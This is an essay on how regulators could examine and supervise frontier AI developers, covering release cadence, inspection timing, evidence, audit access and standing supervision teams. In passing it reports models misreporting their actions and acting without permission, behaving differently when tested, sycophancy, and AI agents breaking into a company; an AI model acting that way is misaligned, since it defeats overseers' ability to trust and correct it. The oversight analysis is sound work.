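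LeadDev lists three small changes that made Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, worse in March and April 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning during a session. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep responses short, which it removed four days later. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that instruction, but InfoQ (2026) reported that broader tests later showed a 3 percent drop in quality.

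The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic acknowledged that neither its tests nor its own use of the tool initially reproduced the problems. An outside examiner with less access would probably have struggled to reproduce them too.

The Claude Code changes hurt only the quality of its programming, but an update can also make a system less safe. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a minor update to its main model. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the new version was less lazy than its predecessor, but wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI's own checks caught the problem before the public got the model.

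### How quickly findings expire

OpenAI's main models give a rough idea of the pace. The company previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, as recorded in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The gaps are 69 and 75 days, or about ten weeks each. (The June preview was only for selected partners. Counting from early July, when the government approved a broad launch, would make the first gap about eight weeks.)

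One of these releases changed the risk class of the company's main model. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, reported that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level on its own cybersecurity scale, and that it was harder to trick into ignoring its safeguards than GPT-5.6 Sol. An examination from August would have understated the new model's hacking ability and might have overstated how easily people could misuse it.

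Suppose that changes that void a finding occur at random, at an average rate of r per year. The chance that the finding still describes the system after t years is e^(-rt), the probability that no such change has occurred. If every release voids the finding and releases come every ten weeks on average, r is 5.2. The finding has a 37 percent chance of still being accurate after ten weeks, 7 percent after six months and about half a percent after a year.

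A supervisor who relies on a finding until the next renewal also needs to know for how much of that time the finding will be accurate. Over a term of T years, the average of e^(-rt) is (1 - e^(-rT))/(rT). With r at 5.2, this is about 10 percent for a two-year term like New York's, 19 percent for one year and 56 percent for a quarter.

Ten percent of two years is about ten weeks. At this pace, an examination's description of the system stays accurate for no more than ten weeks on average, however long the term is. To have an accurate description 90 percent of the time, a supervisor would have to repeat the examination about every two weeks.

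The weakest assumption is that every release voids the old finding. A new model may behave much like the last one in the respects that matter, and companies often keep older models in service, so findings about those remain useful. But the calculation also leaves out changes between flagship releases. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name. The table shows how much the result depends on which changes matter. The second row uses OpenAI's recent pace, and the other rates are illustrative.

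| What voids the finding | How often it happens | Accurate share of a two-year term | One-year term | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to instructions or tools | Every week | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Any flagship release | Every 10 weeks | 10% | 19% | 56% |
| One flagship release in five | Every 50 weeks | 42% | 62% | 88% |
| A change in how the company tests releases | Every 3 years | 73% | 85% | 96% |

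Two gaps between releases are also very little data, and companies don't release models at random times. If releases came exactly every ten weeks, the findings would hold for 77 percent of a quarter if the examiner finished just after a release, but for only 38 percent on average if the examiner finished at an arbitrary point between releases. A supervisor who can choose the date should therefore examine a model soon after its release, unless the law allows an examination before release.

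The last row of the table is the most encouraging for supervisors. In early 2025, an examiner could have found that OpenAI didn't test updates for sycophancy before releasing them and didn't treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release. That finding would have given supervisors warning of the April failure, and it would have stayed accurate through several updates, until OpenAI announced in May that it was changing the process. Findings about processes can still go out of date suddenly, for instance if half the safety team leaves, but a company usually reorganizes its staff less often than it updates its chatbot.

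### Fixed dates or surprise visits

Supervisors must also decide whether to tell companies when the next examination is coming. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) analyzes this choice mathematically. In the model, a firm's quality switches between high and low over time, and the firm can make high quality more likely through hidden effort. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. An inspection costs the regulator money but reveals the firm's true quality to everyone.

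The firm makes an effort only if an inspection is likely to come soon enough to reward it. If w is the time until the next inspection, the expected value of e^(-sw) must be at least q at every moment. The rate s combines how heavily the firm discounts future income with how quickly quality changes, and the threshold q is higher when effort costs more.

If inspections come on fixed dates, the firm has the least incentive to make an effort just after one, when the next is furthest away. The regulator has to set the interval short enough to motivate the firm even then, so the incentive is stronger than necessary the rest of the time. If the chance of an inspection is the same every day, the incentive stays constant. For example, with s at 1 per year and q at 0.5, fixed inspections could be at most 8.3 months apart, but random inspections averaging 12 months apart would work just as well.

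Fixed inspection dates work better when the regulator mainly wants information. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality, so a second visit a week later would reveal little. The regulator learns more by waiting until the old result has become doubtful. Fixed dates also suit firms that already care about quality and need little extra incentive.

When both purposes matter, a mixture can be best. The regulator leaves each firm alone for a set period after an inspection, then inspects some firms immediately and the others at random times. In the same example, the regulator could leave firms alone for three months, then inspect about 28 percent of them immediately and visit the others at random about once a year. Firms would wait 11.6 months between inspections on average, so the mixture would need only slightly more visits than purely random timing.

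The model only partly fits AI. It assumes that an inspection reveals a firm's quality perfectly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both missed problems in their own products. It also relies on the results being published, so that a firm loses customers after a bad one. A supervisor who keeps results confidential would need another penalty to give the firm the same incentive.

The regulator in the model also sticks to its plan, which is harder to do with random visits than with fixed dates. A supervisor who is short of staff can skip a random visit without anyone noticing, but a missed annual examination would be obvious. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a supervisor who can't commit to a plan in advance, and finds that fixed dates work best in that case. In the paper's solution, the supervisor suspends inspections while a firm reports that it is out of compliance, because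 a visit would only confirm what the firm has already admitted.

Inspectors can measure the interval between examinations in units other than months. Varas and colleagues point out that airline aircraft must undergo certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. An AI supervisor could similarly schedule an examination after every third major release, so that examinations would become more frequent if companies began releasing models faster.

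### Random visits in California and India

Field studies show that random inspections can improve safety, but also that choosing the right places to inspect matters a great deal.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that regulators had picked at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar workplaces that they had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 18 percent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

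The researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the original lottery, so they had to find comparable ones themselves. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rated the causal evidence as moderate. The study also doesn't show that surprise helped, because it didn't compare random visits with scheduled ones.

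*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports less encouraging results from an experiment with an Indian regulator that inspected factories for pollution. The experiment doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, each of these plants got one guaranteed extra visit, then had about a two-thirds chance of another in each of the next three quarters. Compliance improved only slightly.

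The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator planned itself. Half the plants normally got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator's targeted visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

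These results are compatible. The California study covered only industries with many injuries and compared inspected firms with firms that had gone at least two years without an inspection. In India, many of the extra visits went to plants that the regulator had good reason not to inspect.

An AI supervisor will oversee only a few large developers but will have thousands of changes it could check. It could focus most of its checks on the changes that look riskiest, such as a new tool that lets a model spend money. It should still check some at random, because a new supervisor won't know which changes cause trouble.

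### Reviews after a change

A review can also start when a company changes its system or reports an incident. The federal government has already tried something like this. At its request, OpenAI limited the June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Reports emerged 12 days later that the government had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this de facto licensing and objects that the government has kept its framework secret. Twelve days fits within a ten-week release cycle, but outsiders can't tell what the government checked in that time because it hasn't published its criteria.

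Incident reports can also trigger reviews. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behavior by its models under a new reporting framework, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). A supervisor could ask for the records behind each case while they are still recent. But if every report led to a full examination, companies would have a reason to report less.

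Reviews after a change are best for checking a new model or a major new tool. They would have done little about the 2025 failures, because Grok's update lasted 16 hours and OpenAI withdrew its own within days. For changes this quick, the company's staff have to do the testing, and the examiner has to check whether they do it properly. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reported Anthropic's promise that every change to the system's instructions would have to pass a broad set of tests. A surprise visit is a good way to check such a promise, because the examiner can pick a recent change and ask for its test results. A fixed yearly examination is better for questions that take weeks to answer, such as whether anyone at the company can really stop a release.

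### When is a change material?

Any rule that triggers a review after a material change must define "material". The simplest approach is to list the changes that count, such as a new model, a new tool that can act outside the system, a weaker safeguard, or access for a new group of users. Companies can follow a list easily, but it covers only the changes its writers thought of. For example, Grok's old instructions came back by accident, so xAI might have reported nothing under a rule that covered only deliberate changes.

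Another approach is for the company to run the same behavioral tests after every change and for a review to start if the results differ by more than a set amount. The results should be compared with those of the last version an examiner reviewed, because many small changes can otherwise add up unnoticed. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and each update lowers a safety score by 3 percent. Compared with the version the examiner reviewed, the score passes the limit at the second update. If the company compares each version only with the one before, no update triggers a review, even though the score has fallen by 26 percent after ten updates.

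Small differences are also hard to measure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in a pass rate from 80 to 77 percent, a company would need to put about 3,000 questions to each version, though fewer may be enough if both versions answer the same ones. Even a large test will miss a change in behavior that none of its questions cover, as happened with sycophancy at OpenAI. A sensible rule would therefore use both the list and the tests, and require a review after a certain number of updates even if neither has triggered one.

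A strict definition can also do harm. OpenAI's new instructions on that Sunday night in April were themselves a change to a system used by millions of people. If the company had needed permission first, the sycophantic version would have stayed in use longer. Companies should be able to make urgent repairs immediately and report them afterwards.

For smaller changes, a complete log may be more useful than a review. In July 2025, after further problems with Grok, xAI published its changes to the chatbot's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code (Willison, 2025). Anyone could then see which lines were new. A supervisor would need a fuller log that also covered tools, safeguards and the surrounding code, since the "MechaHitler" problem began in that code. Parts of the log would have to stay confidential so that attackers couldn't use them.

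### Models used only inside the company

A review that starts at public release comes too late for a model that employees are already using. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly copies of an unreleased model. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, so a rule tied to release would not have applied to it even if the company had kept using it internally. New York's filing rule covers internal use, but for now a company doesn't have to renew its filing when its staff start using a new model.

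Internal versions can also change more often than public ones, because developers keep training and adjusting a model before they release it. If the relevant changes came every five weeks instead of every ten, findings would be accurate for only 36 percent of a quarter. Reviewing every version would be unworkable, and most are probably never used outside testing.

A supervisor could base the timing of reviews on what the company allows a model to do. A review might start when an internal model first gets access to the internet, permission to change the company's own code, or the ability to run for days without a person approving its actions. Switching off a safeguard could also trigger a review. Developers sometimes have good reason to do this, because they can't measure a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The supervisor could allow such a test but require the company to give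 notice and show beforehand that the test environment is cut off from the internet.

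## What evidence would an AI examination have to collect?

An examiner needs records to check a company's answers against. At a bank, some of this evidence comes from outsiders, such as borrowers who reply to inquiries about their loans. With an AI system, the company being examined keeps nearly all of the records. An examiner can still learn a lot by comparing records that different people or machines produced for different purposes. A company can easily embellish a test report, but it would struggle to make the report agree with the release log, the computing bill and the memory of the engineer who ran the test.

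Developers themselves use several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people actively look for bad behavior. It also explains the limits of each.

### Which system is running?

The examiner first needs a register of every version in service, listing each one's model, instructions, tools, safeguards and users, to establish which system the rest of the evidence is about. Without the register, a company could answer every question truthfully while describing only the product that behaves best.

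A developer may run research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly conclude that the flagship is well controlled and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company, an error that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "portfolio blindness".

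Because the company writes the register, an examiner may never hear about a version the company leaves out. The examiner can look for gaps by comparing the register with a day's traffic and with the computing bill, since every running model uses chips. To check that customers get the registered version, the examiner can send the same few hundred prompts to that version and to the one customers use, then compare the patterns in the answers. Even a good match wouldn't rule out different settings for a small group of customers.

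A change log shows what the company altered, when, and who approved it. A log that the release system writes automatically is better evidence than one an employee fills in, but an administrator can often edit either. One remedy is to chain the entries. For each entry, the system computes a short code, or hash, from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Altering an old entry changes its hash and all the later ones. If the company sends its latest hash to the supervisor every week, it can't rewrite older entries without creating a mismatch with the hashes the supervisor holds. The company could still write a false entry originally, or make changes outside the system.

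Even an honest log shows only that somebody reworded an instruction. To learn how this affected the system's behavior, the examiner needs test results.

### Test results and the means to rerun them

A test result shows how one version of an AI system answered one set of questions on one day. The company usually chooses the version, the questions, the scoring method and the number of attempts, so it could run a test five times and report the best score. The examiner should ask for every run, including abandoned ones, and for everything needed to repeat the test: the exact version and settings, the questions, the scoring program and the original answers.

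A rerun won't produce an identical score, because most AI systems vary their answers. Suppose a company reports that its system passed 95 percent of 1,000 questions. If nothing has changed, a rerun should usually score within about two percentage points of that, so 94 percent would be unremarkable but 90 percent would need an explanation.

A successful rerun shows that the company reported its test honestly, but the test may still omit something important, as OpenAI's did with sycophancy. Examiners therefore need to add their own questions and look at how the company designed its tests.

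Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a current project to collect some of this evidence. Staff of Transluce, an AI research organization, plan to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's internal tests capture behavior such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it properly).

Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. An examiner who wants to know how a system treats its users therefore needs records of real use as well as test scores.

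### Samples of real use

Conversation logs and records of the system's actions show what it did with actual customers. The company holds these records, so a sample it selects is weak evidence. It would be better for the company to first give the examiner a numbered list of every session in the period, without the contents. The examiner then checks the total against traffic or billing figures and picks sessions at random. Because the company has already submitted the full list, it can no longer leave out sessions that reflect badly on it.

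Session records contain personal information, sometimes about health or finances. Software can remove names and account numbers, and the examiner can read the rest on the company's premises without taking copies. Someone who mentions a rare illness and a small town may still be easy to identify. The examiner can reduce the intrusion by having a program classify most sessions and reading only those relevant to the examination.

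Logs can be misleading even when nobody has tampered with them. The company may have deleted older sessions, or promised some business customers not to store theirs. A transcript also ends when the user leaves, so a conversation that included dangerous medical advice can look polite and successful to a reader who doesn't know what the patient did next.

### What 300 clean cases can show

Suppose the examiner reads n randomly chosen sessions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 - p)^n. The examiner can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5 percent. The highest rate the examiner can't rule out is the value of p for which (1 - p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3. For small p, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so this rate is about 3/n.

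If an examiner finds no failures in 300 sessions, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. A test of this size is useful for detecting common problems, such as an assistant that misstates the refund policy. But for a service with 10 million uses a day, a rate just under 1 percent would mean almost 100,000 failures a day.

The rule also assumes that the reader recognizes every failure. If the reader recognizes only half of them, the limit doubles to 2 percent. If most of the 300 sessions come from a few heavy users, they provide less evidence than 300 sessions from different people would.

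Suppose an AI system does something very dangerous once in a million uses. At 10 million uses a day, this happens about ten times a day, but a random sample of 300 uses has only a 0.03 percent chance of including a case. To show that the rate is below one in a million, an examiner would need to review about 3 million uses and find no cases. At one minute each, this would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

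Automated screening can make the search manageable. Suppose a program flags one session in 1,000 and catches eight of the ten dangerous ones. The day's 10,000 flagged sessions then contain eight dangerous cases, or one in 1,250. An examiner has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one by reading about 3,100 of the flagged sessions, which takes around 52 hours.

The program still misses two cases a day, hidden among almost 10 million unflagged sessions. The examiner can estimate how much it misses by planting 100 known dangerous conversations and counting how many it flags, although real cases may be harder to recognize than planted ones. Experts can also try to provoke the failure. Success would prove that the failure is possible, but wouldn't show how often it happens. Reports from users, hospitals or the police can reveal harm that nobody thought to screen for.

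### Alerts, incident files and interviews

Monitoring alerts show what a company knew, when it knew it and whether anyone responded. The company sets the threshold for an alert, so a drop from 900 alerts a month to 90 could mean that the system became safer or that somebody raised the threshold. The examiner should ask for the history of the threshold and follow some alerts from start to finish. If one employee closed 400 alerts in the same minute, for instance, probably nobody read them.

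An incident file shows that something went wrong and how thoroughly the company investigated. But the company usually decides what counts as an incident. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, for example, is voluntary, so OpenAI can revise the criteria. Legal definitions can leave gaps too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that California's law did not require a report of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and excludes some model behavior during evaluations. An examiner can look for missing incidents in customer complaints, refunds, lawsuits and messages from outside researchers.

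Interviews help an examiner check whether people work the way the documents describe. A company can influence the interviews by choosing which employees take part, rehearsing their answers or sending a lawyer to sit in. Employees may also forget, protect a colleague or hold a grudge. The examiner can reduce these problems by picking names from the change log, speaking to people separately and asking for a record of anything important they mention. For example, if an engineer says "we nearly stopped the March release", the examiner can ask for the records of that decision.

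### How much access does an auditor need?

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal calculations. Grey-box access lies in between. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds a fourth type, "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as code, documents, data and the company's own test results.

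Auditors want more access to models than companies want to give. Goyal and colleagues tested how much this access matters by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model it could see.

One task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and larger auditors improved the estimates, while access to the model's internals made little difference. This makes sense because the outputs already show how the model treats each group. Someone checking whether hiring software favors men can likewise learn most of what they need by giving it enough applications.

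In a second task, a dishonest company answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors that saw only the model's final predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. Auditors with access to the model's internals did much better, because the internal calculations contain traces of the real input.

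The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internals scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, they scored 0.98. But even with full access and the most data, the detectors' average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, so a supervisor shouldn't treat them as reliable.

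The first two experiments used very small models, and the third used a benchmark, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a commercial chatbot. But the experiments suggest that examiners should decide what they want to know before negotiating over access. A company can sometimes protect its model's internals by allowing more queries, but extra queries may be useless if the examiner is worried that the company might be faking the outputs.

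Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the audit can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal documents, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
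| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

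They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. For a developer just over New York's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to level 2.

Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and would benefit if more companies bought audits. The levels also rest on experience in other industries and on the contributors' judgment. A good test of the levels would be to plant known problems at a cooperating company and see which ones auditors find at each level.

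*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the levels with AEF-1, a less demanding voluntary standard for outside evaluators. AEF-1 sets conditions for access to systems, data and documents. It does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system, so an evaluator could meet the standard without learning that engineers routinely skip a required test.

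Recent reviews have mostly had limited access. In October 2026, Jurkovic and two METR colleagues published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that relied solely on the company's internal version of that report. With only that access, reviewers can find weak arguments but can't tell whether the facts are true. The METR researchers stated this limit clearly, called their review relatively lightweight, and expected the terms of future reviews to differ.

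The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in went further but had strict limits. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

The parties to an agreed audit can still dispute its scope. In November OpenAI invited Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, to send six evaluators for four months. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research then complained that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterization.

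*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, so similar disputes may become more common. Contracts should list the systems, records and staff the auditors can examine, and audit reports should state anything the company refused to provide.

### Vendors' models and open weights

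A business that builds a service on a vendor's model often can't answer questions about the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that such a business typically has the usage logs, instructions and records of the tools the system used, but not the weights or training data. If an examiner asks how the vendor trained the model, the business can only repeat the vendor's marketing claims.

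The best remedy is to ask the business about its instructions, tools, logs and tests, and the vendor about the model. If 30 insurers use one vendor, their supervisors could examine that vendor once and share the findings. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that an audit of a business built on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model.

Businesses can also ask in their contracts for notice before the model changes, the right to stay on a fixed version for some time, and help with examinations. A large bank may get these terms, but a small clinic probably won't. An insurance supervisor may have no legal power over an AI vendor. Even a thorough audit of the model won't show whether it gives sound advice when connected to a particular clinic's records, so businesses still have to test their own systems.

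Anyone can download an open-weight model and run a copy. There is no complete register of users and no central log, and an operator can remove the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues mainly address closed models and say that only part of their framework applies to open ones.

A supervisor can still examine the developer's decision to release the weights. Because users can modify the model, the evidence should include tests of versions without safeguards and versions that testers have retrained for harmful tasks. The supervisor can also examine companies that run copies for many customers, much as it examines other operators. These examinations don't cover anyone who runs a copy privately, and the developer can't recall the weights if a problem turns up later.

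Open weights make some verification easier. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users can evaluate open-weight models independently. A university could rerun the developer's tests without asking permission, which would be much harder with a closed model.

### Trade secrets and answers drafted by AI

Companies have good reasons to protect some of their records. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without safeguards, and a competitor could learn a lot from training logs. But companies can also cite confidentiality to hide embarrassing findings. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) recounts a Reuters report that both companies had sought control over what independent auditors publish, citing the need to protect confidential information.

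Examiners can read sensitive files on company premises, using computers that can't copy them elsewhere. A small team can see the most sensitive material and tell the other examiners only what it implies. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

The examiner's test questions also have to stay secret, so that the company can't train the system on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do too little to protect evaluators. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that can run the examiner's questions on the company's model without revealing the questions to the company or the model to the examiner. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried this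 only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Even if it works on large ones, the public will still have to trust the people who saw the results.

Answers drafted by AI can be fluent and detailed even when the procedures they describe don't exist. Banning AI drafting would be hard to enforce and wouldn't help much, since people have written many empty answers without it.

Examiners should require a record for each factual claim and a named employee who can explain the claim. They can then open a few of the records and interview the employee without the written answers in front of them. A company could still use AI to fabricate the records too, including years of realistic test logs, so examiners should check some claims against records that others hold, such as a cloud provider's bills or a customer's emails. Examiners can use AI to look for contradictions in thousands of pages,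 but they should avoid relying on a model made by the company they are examining.

### Five specimen questions

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme that borrows from American aircraft certification. A regulator would list the requirements for releasing a model, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. The regulator would then verify the experiments. An examination of a system already in use can similarly pair each question with a record and a check. The following questions would suit a system that can take actions for its users, such as a shopping assistant or a programming tool.

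| Question | Record requested | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Which versions were in service on March 1, including those only your staff used? | The register for that day, with each version's instructions, tools, safeguards and number of uses | Compare it with traffic and computing bills; send identical prompts to the live service and the current registered version |
| Which version that you released this year did worst on your safety tests, and why did you release it? | All test runs for that version, the files needed to repeat them, and the release decision | Rerun one test, add new questions, and interview an engineer who worked on the release |
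| How many times last quarter did the system take an action its user had not authorized, and how did you count? | The count, the counting method, and a numbered list of all sessions | Read 300 sessions chosen at random and 300 that a screening program flagged |
| How many monitoring alerts did you receive last quarter, and how long did each wait for a person to review it? | The alert log, every change to the threshold, and the action taken on each alert | Follow 50 alerts to their outcome; plant test cases to see whether they trigger an alert |
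| Which serious failure did you first hear about from someone outside the company? | The original complaint, the incident file, and evidence of the repair | Search complaints and lawsuits for missing cases; try to reproduce the failure in the current version |

Suppose a company answers the question about unauthorized actions with "four, in 4 million sessions", and the examiner reads 300 random sessions. Finding no such action would only weakly support the company's count, because the sample would quite likely be clean even if there had been several thousand. If the examiner finds even one, the count is almost certainly wrong, because if it were right, the sample would have only a 0.03 percent chance of including any of the four.

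## Who would examine AI companies, and should supervision be continuous?

An examiner needs the legal right to demand release logs and session records, and enough time to read them. Few American AI laws provide either. Of the three state laws on frontier developers, only Illinois's requires an outside audit, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator, but they differ on who would examine companies. Examiners could visit a company on set dates or stay there permanently.

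### The case for a standing team

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Peter Wills argues that governments should first learn what AI developers do and hold off on rigid rules. Under his proposal, the law would forbid a company to train a model above some threshold of computing power unless it submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on the company's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then request more information, read internal documents and observe meetings. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

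Supporters of continuous supervision want a standing team of supervisors for each major developer. They argue that a company can game an examination if it knows the questions and the date, but can't easily prepare for a supervisor who may ask for any record at any time.

Large AI developers are also hard to understand from outside, and their own staff understand the models only partly. An examiner who comes once a year may spend much of the visit finding out who does what. Some of the most serious risks may also arise before any release, while a developer uses its newest model for its own research, so there may be no launch date to plan an examination around. A drug regulator, by contrast, can examine a new drug closely and then check the factory from time to time, because most of the uncertainty comes at the start.

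A standing team is expensive, which is why few industries have one. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, five frontier developers would need 75 to 100 people. Even if each person cost $500,000 a year, the total would be at most $50 million, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of a developer with $60 billion in annual sales. Bank and nuclear regulators usually recover such costs through fees on the firms they oversee.

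Most of the supervision would be fairly dull. Large banks send their supervisors some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly, and the supervisors spend most of their time reading them. They also meet managers regularly to ask what convinced them that a particular decision was sound, and occasionally investigate one subject in depth. An AI developer could similarly send its supervisors a daily count of monitoring alerts and a weekly list of changed instructions, and the supervisors could pick one change and trace it from start to finish.

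The team could work mostly from its own offices, as British bank supervisors do. Nuclear inspectors need to be near the pipes and valves, but AI supervisors might need to be at the developer's offices mainly when they inspect a model's weights, which shouldn't leave the building.

Banking offers some evidence that extra attention helps. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), used the fact that Federal Reserve supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each district, so a bank can get more attention simply because its neighbors are small. Banks that got more attention for this reason held less risky loans than similar banks elsewhere and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. All three economists worked at the New York Fed, which supervises banks, and they measured the amount of attention rather than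 whether it was continuous. Still, the result weakens the argument that close supervision must hold companies back.

### What a fixed schedule does better

Periodic review costs less than continuous supervision, and the savings matter more as the number of companies grows. A standing team is affordable for each of five frontier developers but would make no sense for every insurer that uses a claims model. If training powerful models gets cheaper, dozens of companies could pass a threshold that now covers a handful, and the government would have to raise the threshold or assign fewer staff to each company.

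A fixed schedule with published questions also helps companies understand what the law requires. They can prepare, compare their treatment with a rival's and challenge a finding that departs from the rules. Wills concedes that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. The concern is real even when examiners apply the same rules, as federal and state examiners did when they gave the same banks different ratings.

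A team that sees only one company has a harder time comparing it with others. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that supervisors had studied each bank in isolation and missed the dangers created by the links between banks. Supervisors responded with stress tests and reviews that put the same question to several banks at once. Asking companies the same questions on the same date makes them easier to compare.

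But giving inspectors less discretion also wastes visits, as the random inspections of Indian factories showed. An AI supervisor who had to give every subject equal time would spend many hours on things that had never gone wrong.

A standing team is better at gathering information than a yearly visitor, but there is less reason to think it makes better decisions. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of access and still took too long to act. A standing team can always wait for one more report, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is investigating or hesitating. For frontier developers, the best arrangement is probably a standing team that must reach a written decision by a fixed date each year. Companies that only use other developers' models mostly need periodic examinations, with extra visits when something looks wrong.

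### Evasion and capture

A company can keep secrets even from supervisors who have continuous access. Financial firms restrict their employees' use of personal email and messaging for work so that supervisors can read the official channels, but two employees can still talk in person. Supervisors also have far fewer staff than the companies do, so they can't read everything. They rely on summaries written by the company's employees, who can leave out awkward details.

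Supporters reply that companies and supervisors have reason to cooperate because they will keep dealing with each other. A company caught withholding something can expect more intrusive investigations, and a supervisor who asks for needless paperwork will get less help next time. Supporters add that evasion is worse under every other form of regulation. Their argument is mostly right, but a company that meets the same supervisors every week also learns what they tend to overlook. An unannounced visit by a different team would help address this problem.

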